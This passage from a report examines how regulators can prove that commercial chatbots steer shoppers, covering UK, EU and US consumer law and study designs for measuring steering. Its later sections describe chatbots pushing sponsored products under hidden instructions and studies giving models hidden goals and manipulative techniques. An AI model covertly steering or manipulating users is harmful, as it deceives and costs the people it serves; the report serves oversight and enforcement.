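The first involved 1,463 children aged 6 to 12. Each watched five videos, including influencer advertisements, an "unboxing" video in which an influencer opens and shows off a product, and a conventional television-style commercial. Half saw the labelling that official guidelines recommended, and half saw a much more obvious version that the researchers had developed with help from children. In that version, each commercial video opened with a yellow screen and a voice explaining that it was an advertisement, had a yellow frame around the picture throughout,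 and ended with a screen showing that the advertisement was over.

The yellow design raised the share of children who recognised the influencer advertisements from 62% to 70%, and the share who recognised the unboxing videos from 73% to 79%. (The CMA gives the 79% figure as 77%, which is the result for a comparison group of adults with ordinary labels.) The improvement brought children roughly up to the adults' level. But 30% of the children who heard a voice say that an influencer's video was an advertisement still did not identify it as one. With ordinary labelling, 92% of children recognised the television-style commercials.

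At the end, each child chose a prize to play for in a lottery, so the choice was not purely hypothetical. Three of the six prizes had featured in advertisements the child had just seen, and the other three in advertisements shown to other children. The yellow label design helped children recognise advertising, but according to the CMA, they were still more likely to prefer the items they had just seen in the influencer videos, whether or not they had seen that design.

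The Danish authority's second experiment tested 1,410 adults on a simulated Instagram feed of six posts, one of them an advertisement. A yellow frame raised the share who noticed commercial content from 49% to 65%. Highlighting the label raised it from 44% to 62%, but only when the label was below the picture. Changing the words from "paid partnership" to "advertisement" made no difference. Wording had mattered in the Dutch experiment, but participants there had to explain the label, whereas the Danish participants only had to notice that something was commercial.

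Participants then saw a feed of 20 posts and had to pick out the six advertisements. They found 4.3 on average, or 4.7 if all six carried the same style of label. The researchers had already asked them about commercial posts, so participants were probably looking out for such posts. In the first task, which was closer to ordinary scrolling, about half of the Instagram users noticed the advertisement.

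In an ACM experiment on terms and conditions, which of two changes to a payment page worked better depended on whether the measure was opening the terms or understanding them. The research agency Predictiv showed 2,208 people the payment page of a fictitious shop and rewarded them for correct answers to questions about its terms. A notice that this was the last chance to read the terms raised the share who opened them from 8.6% to 30.0%. However, the share of correct answers rose only from 31.8% to 34.5%, probably because the terms were long and complicated, as ACM suggests. A short summary with symbols raised the share of correct answers to 44.7%, although only 6.6% of that group opened the full terms. Neither the opening rate nor the share of correct answers shows whether anyone would have bought something else.

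### Defaults

The UK Department for Business and Trade commissioned Alma Economics' study of defaults, *Research into Potentially Harmful Online Choice Architecture* (2024). Researchers first went through the checkout process on 558 popular shopping sites and apps. They found 412 defaults, on 49% of them. The most common formats were preselected options, such as a ticked box, and "mimicking defaults", where a larger or brighter button makes one option look like the automatic choice.

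The researchers used the survey to choose what the experiment would test. They included delivery because it was the choice that sites most often set by default. Product colour came second, but they left it out because colours usually cost the same. Insurance came third, and they included it as a one-year protection plan. They gave participants two options each time because that was the median number on real sites.

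The 5,889 participants chose a product, such as a kettle or a smart speaker, and bought it on a simulated site resembling a well-known online shop. About half of them chose between free delivery and express delivery for £3. The others chose whether to add a protection plan for 5% of the product's price. Within each half, the control group had to make an active choice, one treatment group saw the more expensive option preselected, and another saw it displayed prominently but not preselected. Each of the six groups had nearly 1,000 people.

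Preselection raised the share who took the protection plan by 60 percentage points and the share who took express delivery by 70. The study wrongly describes these results as "60% more likely" and "70% more likely". Visual prominence raised the share who took express delivery by only 5 points and had no detectable effect on take-up of the protection plan.

These large effects come from a design that is fairly uncommon on real sites. The experiment always preselected the more expensive option, but in the researchers' survey, only 64 of the 284 defaults whose prices they compared were more expensive than the alternative. The researchers concluded that retailers were not generally using defaults to mislead people, and they did not recommend legislation. They needed the survey to reach that conclusion, because the experiment did not measure how often retailers preselect the more expensive option.

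Preselecting express delivery, which cost £3, raised its uptake by 70 percentage points and so added £2.10 to the average participant's bill. Alma Economics instead estimates a loss of £0.93 per shopping trip. It multiplies £3 by the 31-point difference between the effect on people who did not notice that they had a choice of delivery (89 points) and the effect on those who did (58 points). But the researchers did not randomise who noticed. People who overlooked the options may have been less careful shoppers in general, and preselection itself may have made the options easier to overlook. The £2.10 figure is sounder because it comes from a randomised comparison, but it measures extra spending, which equals harm only if nobody valued the faster delivery.

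The researchers also tried to measure harm by asking participants how much they would have been willing to pay. The answers showed no effect, apparently because participants mostly gave a figure close to the price they had just seen. A more informative question, asked after the researchers had explained defaults, was whether participants would make the same choice again. In the delivery experiment, 22% of the preselection group said no or were unsure, against 7% of the control group. So preselection moved about 70 people in every 100 to the more expensive option, but left only about 15 more in every 100 with doubts. The others may have been happy with faster delivery, or may not have cared about a hypothetical £3.

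Participants received a flat fee of £0.90 and none of the goods, so they had little reason to untick a box. This may partly explain why the effects were so much larger than the 27-point average that an earlier review, cited in the study, found across many kinds of default. *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability* (Zac, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when money is at stake, using a fictitious trading platform that offered a financial product and asked people who accepted it to pay immediately. Several dark patterns increased acceptance, but uptake fell distinctly once people had to enter payment details. An experiment that stops when someone clicks "buy" may therefore overstate the effects on sites where payment takes effort. It is probably more accurate for sites that store a customer's card and complete the purchase in one click.

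The studies differ on who is most at risk. In the defaults experiment, preselection affected older people somewhat more. Human and Jones found that the group that overspent most tended to be older, live in rural areas and shop online less often. Zac and colleagues, however, found that susceptibility was largely uniform across income and education and, to some degree, age. An authority should not assume that a design harms only vulnerable customers.

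Both British studies also turned their results into national totals, which are much weaker evidence than the experiments themselves. Alma Economics puts the cost of accidental purchases at about £269 million. It multiplies the number of UK internet users by 16%, the share of participants who remembered making such a purchase in the past year, and by £28, the median cost of a consumer problem in a different survey. None of these numbers comes from the randomised comparison. Human and Jones estimate that commercial rankings could cost headphone buyers £46 million a year. They start from an experimental result, the £4.55 difference in overspending between the two rankings, but apply it to the whole UK headphone market, as though every pair were sold through such a list.

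### Trials with real customers

Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, has run much larger experiments with real customers. In 2016 a CMA investigation found that competition was not working well because too few households were switching supplier. The CMA recommended several remedies and asked Ofgem to test them in field experiments.

One trial involved 2,400 customers of two large suppliers, none of whom had switched for more than three years. Some received marketing letters from rival suppliers, some received a letter from Ofgem with the best offer, and the rest received no letter. Within about three months, 7% of those without a letter asked to switch. The rivals' letters raised this to 13% and Ofgem's letter raised it to 12%.

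In another trial, Ofgem randomly assigned 137,876 customers of two large suppliers to receive either no letter or a personalised letter listing three cheaper tariffs from rivals. The letters carried either Ofgem's branding or that of the customer's current supplier. The CMA reports that 1% of customers switched without a letter, 2.4% after a letter with Ofgem's branding and 3.4% after one with their supplier's.

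Reliably detecting a difference between 2.4% and 3.4% takes about 4,400 people in each group, more than most online experiments recruit. An online experiment would also have missed part of the difficulty of reaching customers by letter, because it would have paid participants to read a letter that many real customers presumably threw away unopened.

In a large randomised trial, customers who switched after receiving a letter saved £50 more on average than customers who switched without one. This comparison was not random, because the letter affected who switched, so it does not prove that the letter led anyone to a better deal. Some of the people who switched because of the letter may have been on especially expensive tariffs and had more to save.

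Field experiments can be much smaller when the effect is large. The FCA worked with one of the UK's largest pawnbroking firms on a trial with 569 customers who were owed money because the firm had sold their pawned items for more than their debt. A simple reminder in a blue envelope raised the share who collected the money from 11% to 22%.

Real account records can also show that a promising change fails. In another FCA field experiment, credit card customers could no longer choose to pay only the minimum each month. Many set up higher automatic payments, but they made fewer extra payments by hand, and some customers set up no automatic payment at all. Their debts did not fall faster. The change would have looked successful if the experiment had measured only what customers chose on the first screen.

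Each of these field experiments depended on a firm's customers and records. ACM's *Sponsored ranking* also drew on information submitted by platforms. The Danish authority and the two British departments did not need a firm's help, but they could not observe real purchases. All the case studies in the CMA's annex tested remedies, such as a clearer label or a letter, which a firm can support without admitting wrongdoing. A firm has much less reason to help an authority test whether its current design harms customers. Even for tests of better information, ACM had to look for volunteers, and its report closes by inviting businesses to take part in studies on their own websites.

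## What the law requires an authority to prove

Suppose the retailer's chatbot recommends the £449 washing machine without mentioning that the manufacturer paid for the recommendation. The authority has the contract, the system prompt that implements it and a record of the conversation. It does not know whether the shopper would have bought the same machine anyway, but in the UK, the EU and the US it does not need to find out. Consumer law there mostly depends on how a practice is likely to affect a typical customer. A court can accept without an experiment that a shopper who knew about the payment would probably have looked at other machines.

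Suppose the chatbot clearly discloses the payment but still talks shoppers into the expensive machine. It has left nothing out, and everything it says may be true. The authority has to show that the way the chatbot talks is likely to change what people decide, and an experiment may be the best evidence it can get.

### Unfair commercial practices in the UK

The DMCC Act prohibits unfair commercial practices, and a commercial practice is almost anything a business does to promote or supply a product to consumers. *Unfair commercial practices* (2025), the CMA's guidance on these rules, distinguishes practices that are unlawful whatever their effect from those that are unlawful only if they are likely to lead the average consumer to make a different transactional decision, meaning a decision about whether, how or on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or cancel a product, or to use a right.

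The table lists what the CMA might have to show in a case against a chatbot. Scripted users are testers or programs that send the chatbot prepared messages.

| What the CMA has to show | Can an experiment prove it? |
|---|---|
| The firm is a trader and the chatbot promotes or supplies products | Not needed |
| The firm used a banned practice, or left required information out of an offer | Scripted users can prove what the chatbot said; no evidence of its effect is needed |
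| Misleading action: the chatbot gave false information, or gave true information in a deceptive way | Scripted users can prove that it made a false statement; an experiment with people can support a claim that true statements deceive |
| Misleading omission: the chatbot left out something people need to know, or hid its commercial intent | Usually not needed if the authority has the contract and the conversation |
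| Aggressive practice: the firm used harassment, coercion or undue influence | An experiment with people can support this |
| The firm fell short of professional diligence | Mostly not needed, because the standard is honest market practice and good faith |
| The conduct is likely to change the average consumer's decision (required for the last four kinds of conduct) | An experiment with people can support this but is not required |

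The Act bans 32 practices outright, including falsely stating that an offer will end soon in order to rush the customer. If a chatbot says that a discount ends tonight, a tester can check the next day. The retailer might reply that the model made up the deadline and nobody meant to rush anyone. That could be a defence to this ban, because the ban refers to the purpose of the statement. But a false deadline can also be a misleading action, for which the CMA has to show a likely effect but not an intention.

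Another ban covers paid promotion in "editorial content in the media" that does not make the payment clear. The CMA gives the example of an influencer who accepts a free holiday and posts about it without a label. It is debatable whether a chatbot's answer is editorial content. An answer from a general-purpose assistant is closer to a magazine review than a shop's own sales talk is. If the ban applies, the CMA has to prove only the payment and the lack of disclosure.

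A chatbot that names a product and its price is probably also making an "invitation to purchase". If so, it must give certain information, including the total price with all compulsory charges. Leaving out a compulsory installation fee would be unlawful even if no customer cared about it. The required information does not include a manufacturer's payment for promotion, although the retailer must identify anyone it is acting for.

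The most natural charge in the washing-machine case is therefore a misleading omission, because a trader must identify the commercial intent of a practice unless the context makes it apparent. The CMA's guidance also covers failing to identify the *specific* commercial intent, which matters because the retailer will argue that everyone knows a shop's chatbot is there to sell. A shopper may well know that the shop wants to sell her a washing machine without knowing that one manufacturer has paid the shop to recommend a particular model.

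If the shop ranks machines by its own profit margin, there is no outside payment to disclose. The CMA could still argue that the shop left out information the shopper needed, or that it fell short of professional diligence, a general standard in the Act that covers practices the more specific rules miss. Undue influence is harder to prove, because the firm must have exploited a position of power to apply pressure that significantly limits the customer's ability to make an informed decision. Under the CMA's guidance, expertise or a customer's unfamiliarity with technology can give a firm such power. A chatbot that repeatedly brings up a user's debts to sell her a loan might meet this test, but calling a washing machine "a solid long-term choice" would not.

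An authority does not have to treat each technique separately. In *Understanding unfair commercial practices*, a set of worked examples, the CMA describes a roofer whose practices, taken together, may be likely to change the average customer's decision. A chatbot's leading question, shortlist and wording might each have an effect too small for an affordable experiment to detect. An experiment that tests them together has a better chance of finding an effect, and a combined effect can be enough for the legal case.

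### The average consumer and real participants

The average consumer is an imaginary person who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The CMA does not have to show that a practice affected any actual consumers. The average consumer is also not a statistical average, so an experiment's results are awkward to apply to the legal test.

Suppose an experiment finds that a chatbot raises the share of people choosing the promoted machine from 20% to 30%. The company will point out that most participants probably chose the machine they would have chosen anyway, and conclude that the average consumer is unaffected. The authority can reply that the Act sets no percentage, and that a 10-point increase is good evidence that the sales talk works on ordinary, reasonably careful people. More data cannot settle the argument, because the two sides disagree about what the law means by a likely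 effect on an imaginary person.

The authority can strengthen its position by measuring clicks through to product pages as well as purchases, because deciding whether to click is also a transactional decision. If the chatbot raises the share of people who go straight to the promoted machine's page from 30% to 65%, the authority can much more easily argue that the chatbot affects the typical shopper.

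If a firm targets a particular group, or could reasonably be expected to foresee that a group is especially vulnerable to the practice, the test becomes how the average member of that group would react. People can be vulnerable because of their age, health, credulity or circumstances, such as losing a job. A firm whose chatbot has a record of a user recently losing her job will find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen her vulnerability. To support such a case, an experiment needs enough participants from the vulnerable group, because a small effect in a general sample could mask a large effect on that group.

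The consultancy Economic Insight objected to the CMA's view that it needs no evidence of actual impact. It argued that this view blurs the distinction between practices that are always unlawful and those whose lawfulness depends on their effect, and risks condemning practices that make no difference to anyone. The complaint about blurring the distinction is overstated, because the CMA must still show a likely effect and the firm can dispute it, perhaps with its own A/B tests. The risk of condemning harmless practices is a good reason for the CMA to run an experiment when it is unclear whether a practice has any effect.

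### How sure the CMA has to be

Before the DMCC Act, only a court could decide that a firm had broken consumer law. The CMA can now decide this itself, as its *Direct consumer enforcement guidance* (2025) explains. It needs reasonable grounds to suspect an infringement before it opens an investigation, and reasonable grounds to believe there is one before it sends the firm a provisional infringement notice. The firm can then inspect the CMA's file, respond in writing and ask for a hearing. To issue a final notice, the CMA must be satisfied on the balance of probabilities, as in other civil cases, that the firm broke the law. This means it must find that the firm more likely than not did so.

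A quick online experiment with a convenience panel could therefore help justify opening a case, even if it is too weak to decide the case. The CMA should have its best evidence ready by the time it issues the provisional notice. The firm usually gets 20 to 40 working days to respond in writing, so it can criticise the CMA's experiment but barely has time to run its own.

When the CMA issues a provisional notice about unfair trading, it can also require the firm to provide evidence that its factual claims are accurate. If the firm cannot, the CMA may treat the claims as false. A retailer whose chatbot calls a machine the quietest in its class should have noise measurements, and a retailer that advertises its chatbot as impartial may have to show how it checked that this is true.

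The maximum fine is £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The CMA's first three infringement decisions led to almost £8 million in fines and almost £2 million in repayments to customers, according to Travers Smith's *B2C businesses 5 key lessons from the CMA's recent consumer enforcement activity*. Many unfair practices are also crimes, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. Prosecutors must prove these crimes beyond reasonable doubt, but for most of them they do not have to prove intent.

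### What the CMA has said about AI agents

AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answering questions. According to the CMA's guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026), a business is responsible for its AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. If the CMA is right, it doesn't need to find out whether the system prompt, the retrieval system or the model's training caused a misleading recommendation before holding the retailer responsible. It would still need to know the cause to tell the retailer what to fix.

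One of the CMA's examples is a comparison service whose agent asks customers what they want and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The CMA expects the service to disclose how much of the market it covers, how it ranks the results and any links it has with suppliers. The results should also match what the customer asked for. A scripted user can check the match by stating a £400 budget and seeing which machines the chatbot recommends. Disclosure is almost as easy to check, provided the authority knows how the ranking really works.

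The research paper, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), warns that agents could steer people toward products that are more profitable but suit them less well. It says it is "likely to be unlawful" for an agent to steer, pressure or mislead consumers in ways that harm their economic interests. This is a useful guide to the CMA's intentions, but it is not the legal test. The DMCC Act has no separate offence of steering, so the CMA would have to show that the agent's conduct was, for example, a misleading omission or an aggressive practice. It would not have to prove that anyone lost money.

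Meta launched Muse, its personal AI agent, in the UK on 24 November 2026. *CMA statement on UK launch of Meta Muse*, published the same day, says that the usual consumer law applies and that the way a firm presents an agent must match how it works in practice. Suppliers must give users the right information at the right time, when they sign up and while they are using the agent. Meta had made its terms and conditions fairer after several weeks of talks with the CMA. The CMA did not find that Meta had broken the law, but it is still talking to the company and plans to review closely how Muse works in practice.

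The CMA could begin that review without measuring consumers' choices. It could list what Meta tells users about Muse, give the agent prepared tasks and check whether it behaves as described. It would need evidence of a likely effect on consumers only if it found a mismatch that was not obviously important.

### The EU directive and the Compass Banca ruling

The UK rules grew out of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, so the main elements of a case are similar. Lewis Silkin's *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024) explains that the directive also uses the test of whether a practice would cause the average consumer to take a different transactional decision. National authorities and courts apply the directive.

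Since 2022, the directive's list of banned practices has included showing search results without clearly disclosing paid advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. The UK's list of 32 banned practices has no equivalent. If a chatbot's list of washing machines counts as search results, an EU authority would only have to prove that a manufacturer paid for its position and that the chatbot did not disclose this.

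Cases about persuasion are harder, and the most important recent ruling is *Compass Banca* (C-646/22), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in November 2024. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) describe the background in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*. An Italian bank offered people insurance when they signed a loan contract. The insurance was optional and covered risks unrelated to the loan, but the Italian competition authority found that many customers thought the loan and the insurance were inseparable. It attributed this to framing, the influence of how a choice is presented. The authority wanted a seven-day gap between the two contracts and rejected the bank's alternative proposals. In 2019 it fined the bank €4.7 million for an aggressive practice.

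The bank appealed, and the Italian Council of State asked the Court of Justice whether the definition of the average consumer should reflect bounded rationality, the idea that people have limited time and attention and make predictable mistakes. The court replied that the existing definition leaves room for such mistakes, because the average consumer is only *reasonably* observant and circumspect. Even a trader that provides all the required information can mislead people by giving part of it too much emphasis.

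A practice is unfair only if it is "duly established" that, in the particular circumstances, it would materially distort the average consumer's behaviour. The risk that it will trigger a bias is not enough. According to the summary of the ruling in IPPT's *CJEU* (2025), offering a loan and unrelated insurance together is not automatically aggressive, even if it is likely to create a framing bias. Once an authority has established that a practice is unfair, it can require a reasonable cooling-off period unless a less restrictive measure would work equally well.

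After this ruling, an authority needs evidence about the practice in question, not only general research showing that people favour the first product in a list. An experiment using the company's own chatbot would suit this well and would be more persuasive than one using a simplified imitation. But the court did not require experiments. National courts can judge for themselves how the average consumer would react, which makes it hard to know in advance how much evidence is enough. Hinrichs and De Hert think that the threshold is rather high and that courts in different countries will probably apply it differently. UK courts may take the ruling into account but do not have to follow it.

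### The AI Act and the Digital Fairness Act

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has separately banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. An authority has to show that the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also show that the technique leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The authority only has to prove that the system distorts behaviour, not that this was the company's objective.

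The requirement of significant harm rules out many ordinary shopping cases. A shopper who overpays by £100 for a washing machine has probably not suffered significant harm, but someone whom a chatbot talks into an unaffordable loan may have. The Act also covers harm to groups, so an authority could argue that small losses across millions of users add up to significant harm. The Act's preamble states that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

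An experiment could support a claim that the chatbot impairs people's decisions, but it could hardly demonstrate significant harm directly, because no ethics review should allow researchers to inflict it on participants. The authority would also need other evidence, such as default rates on the loans the chatbot sold. For a large company, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The 2005 directive is much easier to use against ordinary steering.

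The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which could deal more directly with dark patterns and personalised persuasion. In its 2026 work programme, the Commission scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of the year. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on any proposal before it becomes law, so an authority cannot base a case on it yet. Hinrichs and De Hert doubt the Act will do much more to protect vulnerable consumers, given the EU's recent turn toward deregulation.

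### Deception and unfairness in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring a case on either ground. It normally has to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, the American term for the balance of probabilities. Unlike the CMA, it generally cannot fine a firm for a first violation of section 5.

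| Ground | What the FTC has to show | Can an experiment prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | The firm made a claim or left something out | Not needed for an express claim; a survey or copy test can prove an unclear implied one |
| Deception | This is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably | Scripted users can prove that a claim about the chatbot is false; an experiment with people can support the rest |
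| Deception | The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect people's choices | Not needed where the law presumes it; otherwise an experiment with people can support it |
| Unfairness | The practice causes substantial injury to consumers or is likely to | An experiment with people can support this |
| Unfairness | Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury | An experiment can support this by showing whether people notice the practice |
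| Unfairness | Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury | An experiment can measure some benefits, such as time saved |

The FTC has to identify the claim it is challenging but, as the campaign group Free Press (2026) points out, it does not have to show that the claim deceived any particular consumer. OpenAI's statement that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers is an express claim, so its meaning is reasonably clear and the law presumes that it is material. To challenge it, the FTC would have to show that ads do influence the answers, but would not have to measure what users bought as a result.

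In 2020 the FTC settled a case against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. The FTC alleged that the site called its rankings objective while selling places in them, and the company paid $350,000. An authority can compare what a firm tells its readers with what it sells to lenders without running an experiment.

Implied claims are harder to establish. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) explains that the FTC can rely on the wording alone only if the implied claim is reasonably clear from it. Otherwise it needs evidence of what consumers understood, such as a survey or a copy test, in which people see an advertisement and answer questions about what it means. People who see a chatbot advertised as "an expert in your pocket" might expect impartial advice, or they might dismiss the phrase as a slogan.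 To find out, the FTC could randomly assign people to see either the slogan or a plain description, then ask both groups whether they think payments affect the chatbot's recommendations.

An unfairness claim suits cases where the firm has hidden nothing. The injury must be substantial, but small losses to many people can qualify. If a chatbot discloses a payment and still steers many people to a worse product, an experiment could show that its sales talk causes the loss. The company could reply that the disclosure allowed people to avoid the injury. The FTC would then want to know how many participants noticed the disclosure, and whether those who did chose any better. Because noticing is not random, it would be better to randomise the disclosure's prominence.

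### The FTC's proposal on biased answers

In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft applies the law on deception to companies that steer their AI systems' answers toward undisclosed ideological objectives. The FTC argues that AI companies have told consumers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems aim for the best possible output, so consumers would not expect a hidden objective. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), a company can change those expectations by disclosing the objective repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously.

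The proposal is about ideology, but the same reasoning would apply at least as well to hidden payments. Sayyed argues that the FTC must treat all undisclosed steering alike, whatever its purpose. He also wants the FTC to look at each company's claims separately instead of assuming that the whole industry makes the same implied promise. To support its view of what consumers expect, the FTC cites a report that more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. Sayyed points out that this shows people rely on the answers, but doesn't show what they think the system is designed to do. They might expect it to balance accuracy against safety and tone. A survey could include questions about these expectations and separate questions about payments, which people may find less acceptable.

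Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the proposal covers deliberate design choices and does not treat hallucinations, or made-up answers, as deceptive by themselves. If a chatbot exaggerates the virtues of a sponsored machine in one conversation, that could be a hallucination. If it does so far more often for sponsored machines than for others across hundreds of scripted conversations, chance is not a plausible explanation. The company's documents might then show whether somebody deliberately designed it that way. Even if finalized, the statement would not bind the courts, and any company the FTC pursued could challenge its reasoning.

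The digital rights group EFF (2026) objects that every AI system reflects subjective choices at every stage of its development, so there is no unaltered version to measure distortion against. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to prove political bias. It is less serious for paid recommendations, because an authority can compare the chatbot with and without its commercial instructions and paid placements. The version without them may still favor well-known brands, but the difference between the two shows what the instructions and payments changed.

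## Defining and measuring steering by a chatbot

An authority that asks whether a chatbot steers people may be asking about its capability, its conduct or its effect, and each needs its own evidence. Capability is whether the model can push a product when told to. Conduct is whether the chatbot on the market pushes products, and effect is whether its users choose differently as a result.

### Capability, conduct and effect

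To test capability, researchers write the chatbot's sales instructions themselves, as in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. A positive result shows that a retailer could steer its customers, but it doesn't show whether any retailer does. In that experiment, all five leading models persuaded people about equally well, so an authority can usually assume capability and spend its budget on the other two questions.

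Evidence of conduct comes from contracts, system prompts and large numbers of scripted conversations with the product. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, put 117 real users' queries to ChatGPT and Gemini through their consumer interfaces and through the APIs that programmers use. It argues that auditors should use the consumer interface because shoppers do. Testing the model alone could also miss steering caused by the system prompt, the retrieval system or the memory.

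Some tests fall between capability and conduct. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models a system prompt suggesting that they favour flights from sponsoring airlines. Eighteen of them recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, even though it cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. Models evidently follow a mild commercial hint readily, but the researchers wrote the hint, so the result is not evidence that any actual travel site steers consumers this way.

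The user's wording also affects how often a chatbot recommends sponsored options. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) extended the flight test by having the user phrase the request in four other ways. The most effective wording cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero across two OpenAI models. Any figure for a chatbot's conduct therefore applies only to the prompts that produced it, and an authority should base its prompts on what real users type.

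Measuring a chatbot's effect on people requires observing their choices. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. Adding a clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. This is a good comparison of answers with and without the advertisement, but a doctor might have ignored those answers.

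*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) found that an authority cannot estimate the effect well from the transcripts. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a public policy. They told one version to use manipulative techniques and gave the other no such instruction. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first version's responses contained a manipulative cue, against 8.8% of the second's, yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's minds. Appeals to fear or guilt were even associated with less persuasion. A chatbot whose transcripts contain few manipulative cues could still have a large effect on sales.

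### The comparison condition

The steering effect is the share of people who choose the promoted option with the chatbot as deployed, minus the share who choose it in a stated comparison condition. Suppose 45% of shoppers choose the promoted washing machine after using the retailer's chatbot. With the invented figures below, the steering effect is 15, 20 or 25 percentage points, depending on the comparison condition.

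| Comparison | Share choosing the promoted machine | Steering effect | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral counterpart | 30% | 15 points | What do the commercial instructions and paid placements change? |
| Ordinary search | 25% | 20 points | What changes when people use this chatbot instead of the search box? |
| Chance (one machine in five) | 20% | 25 points | Do people choose this machine more often than a random pick would? |

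All three figures are correct, but the retailer will probably quote the lowest and its critics the highest. The best comparison for a case about steering is the neutral counterpart, the same chatbot without its commercial instructions and paid placements, because everything else stays the same. The 5-point difference between the neutral counterpart and ordinary search is due to the conversation itself. Perhaps the neutral chatbot is good at identifying when someone wants a quiet machine, or training biased the model toward the brand.

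Deleting the sales lines from the system prompt is not enough to create the neutral counterpart if the retrieval system ranks machines by profit margin. If the neutral version is also slower or less friendly, the comparison will include the effect of those differences. And if the retailer trained the model further to favour expensive brands, both versions will share that bias and the 15 points will be too low. The authority would then need a version without the extra training.

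ChatGPT may already have something close to a neutral counterpart. OpenAI lets people on the free tier turn off ads in return for fewer messages a day. Comparing answers with ads on and off would test OpenAI's claim that ads do not influence the answers, as long as the setting changes nothing else about them. The comparison would not show whether the ads below the answers change what people buy.

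Ordinary search is the right comparison for deciding whether chatbots are worse than what they replace, but search has commercial influences of its own. Chance is a fair comparison only if the promoted product is no more attractive than the others, since 45% of people might choose a very good machine without any promotion. Salvi and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly selecting a fifth of their books to sponsor. Without promotion, about 20% of people's choices would have been sponsored books, so chance could serve as the neutral comparison. With their persuasive chatbot, 61.2% of choices were sponsored books, which is 41 points above chance, 39 above a search page that put sponsored books near the top and 34 above a chatbot that merely listed them first. An authority testing a real shop cannot randomise which products are promoted, because the retailer has already decided.

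The comparison condition can itself be persuasive. In the DeepMind study, the control group read cards that argued for one side. The cards on health supplements, presented as reviews from focus groups, were unusually convincing, which Akbulut and colleagues suggest may partly explain why the model seemed least effective on that subject. A company could similarly reduce its chatbot's measured steering effect by comparing it with a pushy salesperson. The authority should specify and justify the comparison in its protocol before it collects any data.

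When nobody can supply a neutral counterpart, the authority has to look for bias in the chatbot's recommendations and the resulting sales. *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2024) examines two ways of testing ranked lists for bias. The first checks whether a platform ranks its own products above others with similar recorded characteristics, which can mislead if the products have attractions that the data do not record. The second checks whether the platform's own products sell worse than others in the same position, which would suggest that it ranked them too high. On data from Amazon, Expedia and Spotify, the two tests sometimes gave conflicting results. The sales test has a further weakness with chatbots, because if the chatbot praises the product it is promoting, that product will sell well and appear to deserve its place.

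### The reversal design

A reversal design avoids the argument about what counts as neutral. The researcher randomly splits participants into two equal groups and tells the chatbot to promote one product to the first group and a different product to the second. If one product is more popular to begin with, that affects both groups equally.

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) tested for steering with two novels by Haruki Murakami. The researchers chose books by the same author, with similar prices and ratings, so that few people would have a strong preference. The 528 participants in the analysis talked to a shopping assistant for up to ten minutes and then made a hypothetical choice. The two system prompts were identical except that the titles were swapped. Swapping them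 moved the share choosing a given book by about 36 percentage points, which the researchers describe as 36% of people switching. Because each participant saw only one version, the figure is the net change.

The researchers left out a neutral version because, they argue, its result would always fall between the other two. That is likely unless the sales talk puts people off, but the neutral result need not be halfway between them. Suppose 68% choose *Norwegian Wood* when the chatbot promotes it and 32% when it promotes the other book. If a neutral chatbot would have produced 60%, promotion gained 8 points for *Norwegian Wood* and 28 points for its rival. The 36-point gap between the two versions is the sum of these effects. Comparing that gap with a 15-point effect measured against a neutral chatbot would make the book chatbot look more than twice as persuasive, even though its average effect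 per book is only 18 points.

The design requires control of the chatbot's instructions, so outsiders can normally use it only to test capability. With the retailer's cooperation or a legal order, an authority could use it on the deployed system by switching a paid placement between two machines. The design also works without human participants. Wu and colleagues chose the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial so that a model's bias toward a particular airline would not distort the results.

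### Showing that people chose worse

None of these figures shows that anyone was worse off. Harm is simplest to show with a test catalogue like the one suggested earlier, with equally good machines at £349 and £449. If steering raises the share of shoppers choosing the £449 machine by 15 percentage points, it costs shoppers an average of £15 each. Outside the test, a retailer will usually argue that the more expensive machine is better.

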